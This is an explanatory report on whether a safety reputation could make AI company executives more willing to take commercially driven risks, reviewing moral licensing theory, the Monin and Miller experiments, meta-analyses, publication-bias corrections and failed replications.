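# Moral licensing from safety credentials at AI companies

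## What moral licensing means and which safety credentials AI companies hold

Moral licensing is a proposed effect in social psychology in which people who have just done something good, or just remembered doing it, behave worse than they otherwise would. Psychologists have looked for the effect in hiring decisions, charitable donations, games that allow cheating, and shopping, and their results conflict.

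Moral licensing may apply to companies that develop advanced AI. Some of these companies tell the public that the technology could do catastrophic harm and that they take particular care with it. They also compete to sell it, which sometimes conflicts with taking care. A reputation for care might make careless choices easier for a company's decision-makers, or it might lead them to keep to the standard the company has announced. Experiments on individuals offer some support for both possibilities.

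*Moral self-licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) describes moral licensing as good behaviour that frees people to do potentially immoral things "without worrying about feeling or appearing immoral". For example, an employee who adds a private dinner to an expense claim on Monday is showing moral licensing if volunteering at a food bank on Saturday made the dinner easier to claim. The definition also covers acts that aren't offences, such as giving less to charity than one otherwise would because of a favour done for a neighbour last week.

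Moral consistency is the opposite pattern, in which a good act makes further good acts more likely. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a blood drive in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, a review that pools experiments of this type. People who agreed to help promote the drive were later more likely to sign up as donors than people who had not been asked to help.

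In moral compensation, a bad act leads to a good one, as when a man snaps at his partner in the morning and does all the washing-up in the evening. *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) describes an experiment by Dutton and Lake in which students who considered themselves unprejudiced looked at slides of interracial couples. The experimenters gave some of them false readings that suggested strong arousal. As they left with their payment, the students who had received these readings gave more to a Black panhandler than the others did.

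### The model experiment

Monin and Miller's paper brought licensing to prominence, and its second study shows clearly how researchers test for it. Each of 132 Princeton undergraduates first chose one of five applicants for a starting job at a large consulting firm, based on a photograph, name, college, grade average and degree subject. The fourth applicant was the best, with a prestigious college, an economics degree and the highest grades. The other four were always White men. Monin and Miller varied only the identity of the top applicant, who was a White woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a White man for the control group. More than 83% of the students picked the top applicant. Most students outside the control group had therefore just chosen a woman or a Black man, while most of the control group had chosen a White man with the same record.

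After three filler questions, the students made a second decision. Half imagined running a small cement company that needed a representative to visit building sites and bargain hard with foremen. The other half imagined being the police chief of a historically White town, where the officers told racist jokes and a Black patrolman had quit within a year over hostile working conditions. The first group rated whether the job was better suited to one gender, and the second whether it was better suited to one ethnicity, on a seven-point scale with "no" in the middle. Monin and Miller wrote both scenarios to give respondents a respectable reason to favour a White man, since the workplace looked hostile to anyone else.

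Students who had been able to hire a woman or a Black man in the first task averaged 4.8 on the second, against 4.4 in the control group, where 4 meant no preference. The gap was similar for sexism and racism, and for male and female students. It widened to 4.9 against 4.3 when Monin and Miller left out the 22 students who had passed over the star applicant. Both groups stayed fairly close to neutral, with the first group leaning slightly more towards the White man.

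The good deed in this experiment was choosing the star candidate, which revealed almost nothing about a student's attitude to women because turning her down would have meant hiring someone worse. Monin and Miller stress this point and compare the choice to tokenism, in which an organisation advertises its few minority employees as proof that it treats everyone equally.

In a typical moral licensing experiment, the researcher gets participants to do, recall or imagine something good, then measures how ethically they behave in a second task. A control group first does something morally neutral, or nothing at all, to provide a baseline.

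Without that baseline, the results are hard to interpret. Ferguson and colleagues mention a study by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a recent good deed gave less to charity than people who recalled a recent bad one. This could mean that the first group felt licensed to give less or, equally, that the second group gave more to make up for the bad deed. Monin and Miller's first study included a baseline. Some students judged five crude statements about "most women", which were easy to reject. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which were harder to reject, and a third group judged none. All then answered the cement company question. Men averaged 5.1 after the "most" statements, 4.4 after the "some" statements and 4.6 with no statements. Compared with the group that saw no statements, rejecting blatant sexism had moved men towards favouring a man, while the "some"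 wording had made no reliable difference. Women's answers barely differed between conditions, possibly because the statements insulted them.

Monin and Miller argue that a good record makes people more comfortable acting on a doubtful motive they already have, but does not add to their wish to act on it. Their third study, with just 30 students, suggests that some of this comfort does not depend on others knowing about the record. Students who had hired the Black star candidate favoured a White police officer about equally whether the same experimenter collected both answers (4.9) or a second experimenter, apparently unaware of the first choice, collected the later one (4.8). The control group averaged 4.2. By analogy, a company under competitive pressure would already have a commercial motive, and a good safety record would weaken its hesitation to act on that motive.

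### Effect size and publication bias

Whether a gap of 0.4 points is large depends on how much the answers vary. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures that variation, and call the result an effect size. They write it as d, or as g when they correct for small samples. The test statistic for Monin and Miller's second study implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so d is roughly 0.44.

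By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve and we draw one student at random from each group, an effect of 0.44 means that the student with the good record shows the stronger preference for a White man about 62% of the time. The figure would be 50% with no effect and about 56% with an effect of 0.2.

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. This experiment had 71 students in the credentials groups and 61 in the control groups. With groups that size, a difference must be at least about 0.34 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true effect were only 0.1 standard deviations, most experiments of this size would miss that threshold and a few would pass it by chance. If journals published only those few, every published estimate would be more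 than three times too large. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, so it has the same error unless the analyst finds the unpublished results or corrects for their absence.

In *Revisiting moral licensing*, Peer Community in Registered Reports describes the moral licensing literature as mixed and affected by substantial publication bias. To prevent this bias, its reviewers accept a study's plan before anyone collects the data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used this format in *Licensing via Credentials* to rerun Monin and Miller's second study with 932 participants, and found no consistent effect.

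### Three kinds of safety credential

A safety credential is anything that marks an AI company as safety-minded, such as a reputation, a published safety framework or a founding mission. The companies that matter most here are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), because outside reviewers rate them above their competitors.

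The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, publishes one public measure of reputation, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from risk assessment to governance. Anthropic came first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. A company can therefore be more careful than its competitors and still get mediocre marks. eWeek also points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

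A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example of such a policy in use. The company's tests indicated that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

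Unlike laws, these documents are written by the companies themselves, which can change them. OpenAI was already revising its Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that company frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear rule about who decides. A framework can therefore be strong or weak evidence of care, and Monin and Miller's argument about easy good deeds suggests that even a weak one might reassure the people who hold it.

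Founding missions are broader and vaguer credentials. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic restated its purpose in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic says there that it develops advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity" and calls this its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in the prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also warns investors that it may not achieve this purpose. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as an attempt to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal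 company.

All three kinds of credential differ from the good deed in the Princeton experiments, where the students had made the first choice themselves. Most people at an AI company did not found it or write its safety framework, and they acquired its reputation when they took the job. Monin and Miller suggested that people can gain moral credentials by belonging to a group, but they left that idea for future research to test.

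### What counts as a commercially driven choice

In this report, a commercially driven choice is a decision that serves revenue, funding or market position even though the company's own safety commitments give a reason against it.

Selling a product meets only the first. Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times. That growth does not by itself break a promise, because none of the three credentials is a promise to avoid commerce, and a company that says it builds AI for people's benefit has to get the AI to people somehow. Licensing also requires an act that a person would otherwise hesitate to do, and an executive has no particular reason to hesitate over an ordinary sale.

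Suppose instead that a company has promised to complete a set of tests before each release. Launching after completing them is ordinary business, but cutting them short because a rival is about to launch is a commercially driven decision in the sense used here. The decision might still be defensible, for instance if the remaining tests had turned out to be worthless, because the term means only that a commercial interest conflicted with a commitment.

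Real cases are less clear-cut. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI systems help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from CBS News, reports that the company also acknowledges in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The plan therefore serves Anthropic's market position, and Anthropic itself has given a safety reason for caution about it. An executive could still defend the plan in good faith by arguing that a less careful company would otherwise get there first. The cement company scenario similarly gave its readers a respectable reason for the choice that a doubtful motive would also have favoured.

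The control group is much harder to reproduce outside the laboratory, because nobody assigns safety credentials to AI companies at random. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, but it differs from Anthropic in its home government, funding and market, so its conduct is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without a framework. The public record can establish that a commercially driven choice came after a safety commitment, but not whether the same people would have hesitated longer without that commitment.

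## Moral credits and moral credentials

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a good deed would make someone less hesitant to do something questionable later. On the credits account, the person still thinks the later act is bad but feels that the good deed offsets it. On the credentials account, the good deed changes how the person interprets the later act, so that it no longer looks bad. The two accounts lead to different predictions about which decisions a safety record would make easier and how long the effect would last.

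### The credits account

The credits account treats moral standing like a bank balance, with good deeds as deposits and bad deeds as withdrawals. The balance is the person's moral self-image, or how good they currently believe they are. People let themselves fall short of what they think is right as long as the balance stays above a personal minimum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager's self-image stands at 5 and she won't let it fall below 4. She refuses to do an act that lowers it by 2 points, because that would leave her at 3. If she then does a good deed that adds 3 points, she rises to 8 and can do the act twice. A third time would take her down to 2, so she refuses. Her view of whether the act is wrong never changes. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, bad deeds that people offset in this way "don't have to be rationalizable".

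Nisan and Horenczyk (1990), in *Moral balance*, tested an early version of the idea in two studies. Participants were more willing to allow a lapse by someone who generally behaved well than by someone who generally behaved badly, and thought the well-behaved person should feel less guilty about it. This difference might come entirely from harshness towards people with bad records. Merritt and colleagues point out that participants were not significantly more willing to allow a lapse by a well-behaved child than by a child with a mixed record.

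An experiment by Khan and Dhar, which Merritt and colleagues describe, fits the account better. People who had imagined doing something altruistic, such as volunteering, were more likely than others to choose a luxury like designer jeans over a necessity like a vacuum cleaner. They also rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and this rise in self-image statistically explained their choices. Volunteering has no bearing on whether jeans are frivolous, so imagining a good deed probably didn't change how they saw the purchase.

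People may even use moral credits before earning them. In another of Khan and Dhar's experiments, participants picked a cookie over a low-fat yogurt more often when they expected to face the same choice again a week later. Expecting a second choice reduced their guilt, presumably because they planned to choose the yogurt next time. If the same holds for companies, a plan to do safety work next year could make a questionable decision easier today.

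### The credentials account

People can't always be sure of their own motives. Merritt and colleagues give the example of an employer who fires a Black employee, either out of racism or because the employee is incompetent. If the employer has a record of treating Black colleagues fairly, racism seems the less likely motive, both to other people and to the employer. The firing then feels legitimate, and the employer hasn't used up any moral credit.

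A person need not be a hypocrite to show the credentials effect. Monin and Miller argue that unprejudiced people use their record to stop worrying about saying the wrong thing, while prejudiced people use it in the hope of getting away with something. They repeated the police chief scenario with 191 participants who had answered questions earlier in the semester about how much they avoided prejudice out of personal conviction and how much to escape disapproval. The effect appeared again, and neither motive changed its size. If that result carried over to AI companies, a safety record could affect sincere executives as much as cynical ones, though the evidence comes from a single college population.

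The account depends on ambiguity, because a good record protects a man's confidence in his motives only when his conduct has a plausible innocent explanation. A second calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a man's record makes him 80% confident that his motive for his next act is decent rather than selfish, which is odds of 4 to 1. If people with either motive would be equally likely to do what he is about to do, he learns nothing from the act and stays at 80%, however often he repeats it. If selfish people would be ten times as likely to do it, the odds fall to 4 to 10, and his confidence drops to about 29%.

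Monin and Miller also suggest that a good record can make a clear violation harder to commit. They compare their experiments with the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one. In the standard example, someone who has answered a short telephone survey is more likely to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Refusing the inspection would make the earlier helpfulness look shallow. In the hiring experiments, by contrast, the earlier choice made the later one look innocent. Monin and Miller think that if their second question had been more plainly about prejudice, the students with good records might have answered more carefully than the others.

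### Where the predictions differ

Researchers call two acts "same-domain" if they involve the same moral issue, such as two decisions about race. A record of hiring fairly helps explain an ambiguous promotion decision, but it can't make theft look innocent. Credentials should therefore license only ambiguous acts in the same domain as the good deed.

Moral credits should license a wider range of acts than moral credentials. Early versions of the account set no limits on which acts credits could license, but later versions, which Ferguson and colleagues summarise, exclude acts that would make a person look like a hypocrite. An act would do this if it is both clearly wrong and in the same domain as the good deed.

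| Later act | Credits account | Credentials account |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, same domain | Licensing | Licensing |
| Ambiguous, different domain | Licensing | No licensing |
| Clearly wrong, same domain | No licensing (later versions) | No licensing |
| Clearly wrong, different domain | Licensing | No licensing |

In Monin and Miller's hiring experiments, the second choice was ambiguous and in the same domain as the first, a case in which both accounts imply licensing. A student who hired a Black consultant and then favoured a White police officer might have been using up credit or relying on credentials. The failed replication by Xiao and colleagues tested the same case, so it counts against both explanations.

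Merritt and colleagues propose two ways to distinguish the accounts. Researchers could ask people how bad the later act is. If credits explain the behaviour, people with a good record will condemn the act as strongly as anyone else but feel more comfortable committing it. If credentials explain it, they will condemn the act less. Researchers could also track how people feel and behave afterwards. Someone who has used credits should feel worse about themselves and eventually stop, whereas someone relying on credentials should feel no worse and could continue as long as each new act can be interpreted as innocent.

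In 2010, Merritt and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to use these tests in published work, and that most existing results fitted both accounts. A study by Effron, Cameron and Monin, however, favours credentials. Obama supporters who had just had a chance to endorse him were more likely to say that the police job suited a White officer, but endorsing John Kerry, a White Democrat, had no such effect. This suggests that the good deed had to concern race.

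In Mazar and Zhong's experiment on green shopping, participants who chose products from a mostly environmentally friendly range later cheated more in a task that paid money, and took more cash than they had won. This favours the credits account, because buying green products can't make taking someone's money look honest. However, Ferguson and colleagues report that a later team failed to replicate the result, so it is weak support for the account.

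Ferguson and colleagues tried to test the predictions across the whole literature. They found only one study that had directly varied how ambiguous a person's own later act was, and none that had varied both ambiguity and domain. They didn't think coders could judge ambiguity fairly without knowing how participants saw the situation, so they treated failing to do something good, such as giving less to charity, as ambiguous, and doing something bad, such as cheating, as clearly wrong. On this coding, the credentials account implies licensing only when people hold back from a good act. Instead, they found an average effect size of 0.25 in the "clearly wrong" category and no reliable licensing outside it. They concluded that current theories can't readily explain the pattern.

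This result is limited evidence because the substitute is crude. Monin and Miller designed the cement company question to be ambiguous, but saying that a job suits a man better would presumably be coded as clearly wrong, because it is something a person does rather than a good deed withheld. Some of the licensing that Ferguson and colleagues found for bad acts could therefore come from acts that participants thought were defensible.

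Merritt and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single true account. They suggest that credentials operate mainly within a domain and credits mainly across domains, and that both can operate at once. Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, found support for part of this when they asked people to judge someone else's conduct. The combined account is plausible but hard to refute, because it allows for licensing in every case except a clearly wrong act in the same domain as the good deed.

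### A worked example

A hypothetical AI lab has publicly ruled out taking money from an investment fund because the fund pushes companies to launch products quickly. In March, the lab delays a new model by three months to finish safety tests, and loses sales as a result. In July, the lab is short of money, and its chief executive accepts the fund's offer of $2 billion.

On the credits account, she thinks something like, "We said we wouldn't take this money, and our reasons were good. But we gave up three months of sales to do the right thing, so we can allow ourselves this." She feels uneasy after she signs. If the fund returns in December with a second offer, she will find it harder to accept, unless the company has since done something else she is proud of.

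On the credentials account, she thinks, "We gave up three months of sales for safety, so we are obviously not a company that an investor can rush. We're taking this money to pay for careful work, and the old rule was never meant for that." She feels no unease. In December, the March delay still supports the same interpretation, so she can accept again.

The reason for the original refusal matters. Here, both the delay and the refusal were about taking enough time to be safe, so they belong to the same domain. Suppose instead that the laboratory had ruled out the fund's investment because the fund belonged to a government that jails its critics. Delaying a model would not show how the chief executive regards political prisoners. On the credits account, she could still feel that she had earned some leeway, but her safety credentials wouldn't make the investment look any better.

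She would struggle to find an innocent reading of the deal if the laboratory had promised in writing never to take the fund's money and the contract gave the fund a say over release dates. Accepting might also make the March delay look like a publicity exercise, which would give her a reason to refuse. Monin and Miller's argument suggests that the delay would then make her more hesitant. Under the later versions of the credits account, she would also have no licence, because accepting would make her look like a hypocrite.

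She might have accepted the money even if the laboratory had never delayed anything, because it was about to run out of cash. In that case, her decision wouldn't be licensing on either account. Her public statement wouldn't help us tell, since she would have reason to give the respectable explanation whatever she privately thought. Messages from the week of the decision would be more useful. "We've earned this one" would suggest credits, and "this isn't really what the rule was about" would suggest credentials.

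### Four things that resemble licensing

Dissonance reduction relieves the discomfort people feel after acting against their beliefs, for example by finding an excuse afterwards. If the chief executive takes the money, feels bad about it and only then remembers the March delay, she is reducing dissonance, because the delay played no part in her decision. In moral licensing, the good deed affects the decision.

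Outside an experiment, it can be hard to establish whether someone looked for a moral licence before or after making a decision. Effron reports in a review of the field that people who need a licence can create one by reinterpreting their past behaviour as moral credentials, or by exaggerating how bad the things they chose not to do would have been. An executive who searches her memory for good deeds while she is still deciding may be licensing herself. If she does the same a day after signing, she is making excuses. An interviewer who asks a year later will probably hear the same story in both cases.

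Moral disengagement is how people stop their moral standards from applying to what they do. They might describe a harm in softer words, pass responsibility to a superior, or point to someone who behaves worse. None of these requires a previous good deed, so we can separate disengagement from licensing by asking whether the justification would work just as well without a good record. "The board made me do it" would work just as well. "If we don't build it, a less careful company will" is harder to classify. It relies on a comparison with someone worse, which is disengagement, but it also relies on the speaker's company being careful, which a safety record makes easier to believe.

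Ethics washing is the deliberate display of ethical commitments to win other people's approval or deflect their criticism, with little change in conduct. Moral licensing doesn't have to be deliberate, and it can affect someone who did the good deed sincerely. A company's sincerity about its safety framework is therefore not evidence against licensing. Evidence that the company wrote the framework for show also doesn't establish that anyone felt licensed by it.

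However, people sometimes seek credentials on purpose. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that participants who expected to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. In one experiment of this kind, described in the 2010 review, participants saw one Black and one White applicant and knew they would have to choose between them 24 hours later. Before choosing, they judged whether five ambiguous incidents, such as a police officer stopping a Black man who matched a suspect's description, were racist. When the White applicant was better qualified, participants called more of the incidents racist, presumably to feel or appear more sensitive before they chose him. A company that publicises its safety work shortly before an unpopular deal might be doing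 something similar, and the publicity could reassure its own executives as well as the public.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because of better protection, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes. It can be reasonable. If new safeguards halve the chance that each model release causes serious harm, a company can release twice as many models with the same expected harm. A company that speeds up for this reason isn't engaging in moral licensing, because its earlier safety work has made each later release less dangerous.

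In licensing, a good deed makes a later act feel more acceptable without making it safer. The three-month delay in the example may have made the model safer, which would be a good reason to release it in June. But the delay did not reduce the influence the fund would gain over later releases, so it was no reason to take the money.

Suppose a company's safeguards cut the risk by a tenth, but its executives behave as though the safeguards had cut it by half. The extra risk might come from licensing, from an honest mistake about how well the safeguards work, or from both. One way to find out is to see how the same executives respond to an equally effective safeguard that a regulator requires. If they take on as much extra risk, they are responding to the protection, since they can claim little moral credit for obeying an order. If they take on less, pride in their own good work may explain the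 difference.

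## How well the laboratory findings have replicated

Both accounts assume that a good deed makes people behave worse afterwards. The first reviews to pool the experiments found a modest effect. Researchers who later used larger samples or corrected for publication bias have mostly found a smaller effect, no effect, or moral consistency.

### The first averages

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 comparisons, with 7,397 participants in total, between people who had done a good deed and a control group. The average effect size was 0.31, between the conventional thresholds for a small and a medium effect.

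The three psychologists did the review partly because they and their colleagues had found licensing hard to reproduce. They searched journals and dissertations, and asked for unpublished results on mailing lists and at a conference. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, as we would expect from publication bias. No other factor they tested reliably changed the size of the effect, including whether the later act was real or hypothetical and whether it was in the same domain as the good deed.

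In *Moral licensing*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) found almost the same average, 0.32, across 106 effects. The agreement adds little evidence, because the two reviews shared about 85 effects. They also found that published effects averaged 0.49, while unpublished ones averaged 0.09. They calculated that it would take 4,531 more studies with null results to make their overall average statistically indistinguishable from zero.

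Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, explain why that number isn't reassuring. The calculation assumes that the missing studies have an average effect of exactly zero. If licensing doesn't exist and journals publish only the positive results that arise by chance, the unpublished studies will have a negative average effect, and far fewer of them would be enough to cancel the published average.

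Kuper and Bott also found mistakes in the data. Two of the 106 effects, both from Mazar and Zhong's experiment on green shopping and cheating, had values above 3. An effect that large would mean a random green shopper behaved worse than a random member of the control group about 99% of the time. Mazar and Zhong had labelled their standard errors as standard deviations, which made the participants' behaviour look far more uniform than it was. The two values should have been a single effect of 0.53.

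The choice of studies raised the averages too. When researchers had predicted licensing in one condition of an experiment but not in another, Blanken and colleagues generally kept only the first. For example, Conway and Peetz expected people to feel licensed by a recent good deed but not by a distant one, so the review counted only the recent deeds. Ferguson and colleagues object that both reviews also left out whole lines of research in which nobody predicted licensing, such as the foot-in-the-door experiments, which usually show consistency. An average that excludes them measures licensing where psychologists expected it, and is little help in estimating what a good deed usually does.

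### Correcting for publication bias

After fixing the errors and merging results from the same participants, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects with an average of 0.27. They then corrected this average for publication bias in two ways.

The first method, PET-PEESE, relies on chance distorting the results of small studies more than those of large ones. Small studies would still show about the same average effect as large ones if journals published everything. But if journals prefer positive results, they mostly publish small studies whose estimates chance has inflated, so small published studies show larger effects than large ones. PET-PEESE fits a line through this pattern and extends it to a hypothetical study so large that chance plays no part.

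This line plots published effect size against standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For an experiment with 22 people in each group, the standard error of the effect size is about 0.30, and Kuper and Bott's line predicts a published effect of 0.36. With 400 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.07 and the predicted effect drops to 0.05. At a standard error of zero, the line gives the corrected estimate of -0.05. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate, or the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from -0.26 to 0.16.

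The second method, a selection model, estimates the average true effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to appear in the literature compared with a significant one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a literature contains 40 significant and 40 non-significant results, but the sizes of the effects imply there should have been 120 non-significant ones. The model would estimate that only a third of the non-significant results appeared, and would lower the average effect to account for the missing 80. For moral licensing, the corrected estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

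One of the two answers means that the average effect is roughly zero, and the other that it is small but real. PET-PEESE can overcorrect for publication bias. If researchers knew in advance which effects would be small and recruited more people to detect them, large studies would show smaller effects even without publication bias. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, since nobody could reliably predict when licensing would be stronger or weaker.

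The selection model may correct too little for publication bias. Kuper and Bott assumed that studies became easier to publish once they passed the conventional significance threshold, but licensing researchers have sometimes treated near misses as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the threshold to include near misses, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They had not planned this analysis, so it carries less weight than the main result. On the other hand, allowing for publication bias did not significantly improve the fit of the model with the conventional threshold.

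The two methods' estimates differ most for North American studies, where PET-PEESE gives -0.13 and the selection model gives 0.31. For European studies they give 0.10 and 0.11. If the higher North American estimate were right, it would be the relevant one for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American. Overall, Kuper and Bott conclude that the average effect is very small and that even 0.18 may be too high.

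### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In an experiment with two equal groups and the usual 5% significance test, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here, d is the true effect size. A difference between the groups has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of doing so. Because the formula squares the effect size, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

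The 91 comparisons in Blanken and colleagues' review averaged 81 participants each, or about 41 per group. The table shows how many people an experiment needs to detect effects of different sizes, and how often one with 41 people per group would detect them.

| True effect size | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 41 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (an original result from Monin and Miller) | 21 | 97% |
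| 0.31 (Blanken and colleagues' average) | 164 | 28% |
| 0.18 (Kuper and Bott's higher estimate) | 485 | about 13% |

Ferguson and colleagues give an effect size of 0.87 for Monin and Miller's research. That is about twice the 0.44 implied by Monin and Miller's second study, so it presumably comes from another of their experiments. A researcher who relied on the 0.87 would have thought 42 participants were enough, but would need 970 if the true effect is 0.18.

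Kuper and Bott recommend at least 766 participants in total to detect an effect of 0.18. They assume a one-tailed test, which needs fewer participants than a two-tailed test but can detect only licensing, not consistency. Several teams have found consistency, so the larger two-tailed sample is safer.

The early experiments had so little statistical power that most should have failed to detect licensing even if it were real. So many positive results from small samples are therefore a reason for suspicion. Journals may have rejected null results, or researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked.

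### Direct replications

In a direct replication, researchers repeat an earlier experiment as closely as they can, usually with more people. They know about every result they obtain, which avoids the main weakness of a meta-analysis.

Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated two experiments by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin. In the original experiments, students wrote a short story about themselves using positive words like "generous", negative words like "greedy", or neutral words. Those who used the positive words then gave less to charity and cooperated less. Compared with the neutral group, the effects were medium-sized, at about 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. The confidence intervals ran from about -0.1 to 1.3, so even the original data were consistent with positive words having no effect.

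In the first replication, 105 students in the Netherlands copied out nine words, wrote their stories and said how much they would pledge to a good cause. In the second, 150 students imagined managing a factory and said how often they would run its costly pollution filters, which their competitors had all agreed to run 60% of the time. The positive words made no reliable difference in either experiment.

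The third replication gave both tasks to 940 Americans online. Again, people who had written about their good traits behaved much like the neutral group. But people who had written about their bad traits pledged more money than either of the other groups. Comparison with the neutral group showed that this was moral compensation. Without that group, the researchers would still have seen a significant difference between the positive and negative groups, and might have called it licensing.

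The pooled average effect across the two original studies and the three replications was 0.07, with an interval from -0.20 to 0.35. Kuper and Bott later found that both early meta-analyses had entered the replications with the wrong sign. The meta-analyses had therefore counted two student samples as evidence for licensing when their results leaned slightly towards consistency.

One weakness of these replications is that between 44% and 56% of participants ignored the instructions, for instance by writing about somebody else or by saying that they were not particularly caring. The researchers still found no licensing when they looked only at people who had described their own good traits. Writing a story with flattering words may not feel like a good deed, in which case the failed replications are evidence against this method more than against licensing in general.

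Other teams repeated experiments with more recognisable good deeds. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová replicated Mazar and Zhong's green shopping experiment three times, with 1,274 participants in all, compared with about 80 in the original. Kuper and Bott report that the replications showed no evidence of licensing. Rotella and Barclay repeated Conway and Peetz's experiment on recalled deeds and charity, and Ferguson and colleagues report that the result reversed. People who recalled a good deed gave more than those who recalled a bad deed or something neutral, a pattern called moral consistency.

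The best result for licensing comes from Many Labs 3, in which many research teams ran the same experiments to test whether students who take part late in a semester make worse participants than those who take part early. One experiment was Monin and Miller's. With 3,134 participants, the teams found a licensing effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. If the participants were split evenly between two groups, the project had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.10, so its positive result is much harder to dismiss than one from a small sample. The result also suggests that the original experiment overstated the effect almost sixfold.

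Xiao and colleagues then repeated Monin and Miller's second study, the one with the star job applicant, using American participants recruited online. For the question about the White police officer, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they included. For the question about a man representing the cement company, it was between -0.50 and -0.38. The negative values mean that participants who had been able to hire a woman or a Black man were less inclined than the control group to favour a man. This effect is far larger than the one in Many Labs 3, so it is unlikely to be just noise around a small licensing effect.

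The range of estimates reflects a problem with the original scale, which ran from preferring a woman or a Black candidate, through neutral, to preferring a man or a White candidate. Monin and Miller's analysis treated each step along the scale as more prejudiced than the last. In *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*, part of the published exchange over their plan, Xiao and colleagues point out that a preference for women is not obviously more moral than no preference. They therefore decided to analyse the data both with and without the people who gave such answers, and the conclusion was the same either way.

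Xiao and colleagues also tested the credentials account's prediction that a record in one domain should license acts only in that domain. They gave some participants the chance to hire a woman and then asked about race, or the other way round. They found no evidence that these mismatched credentials worked less well than matching ones, but this is weak evidence against the credentials account because neither kind produced consistent licensing.

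### Tests of the whole literature

*Moral Licensing*, a presentation by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes a large replication project that chose studies at random, which avoided favoring famous experiments or ones that already looked doubtful. The team started with 224 articles linked to earlier reviews of licensing and found about 110 experiments that they could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students in a seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, each repeated one of them with 2.5 times the original number of participants. They registered their methods and analyses in advance, and a second student checked each replication.

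The students ended up with 25 findings, because some experiments tested licensing under two conditions.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No reliable effect | 24% | 72% |

Two of the 25 findings (8 per cent) replicated, and one of those was only marginally significant. The clear success was a study by Berger and colleagues of dishonest income reporting, apparently one in which people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose declared less taxable income. This task resembles work at a mission-driven company more than most licensing tasks do. But even if none of the effects were real, 25 independent tests would produce at least one false licensing result almost half the time.

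The 72% of tests that found no reliable effect are weaker evidence against licensing than they seem. If a typical original study had 41 people per group, a replication 2.5 times as large would have about 100, and would detect an effect of 0.18 only about a quarter of the time. If every effect were that size, we would expect about six licensing results from 25 tests. Donnelly and colleagues report two at most. The five consistency results are more informative, because chance alone would produce about one or none. Three were about charitable giving and two about environmental behaviour. In some of these experiments, a good deed seems to have encouraged another.

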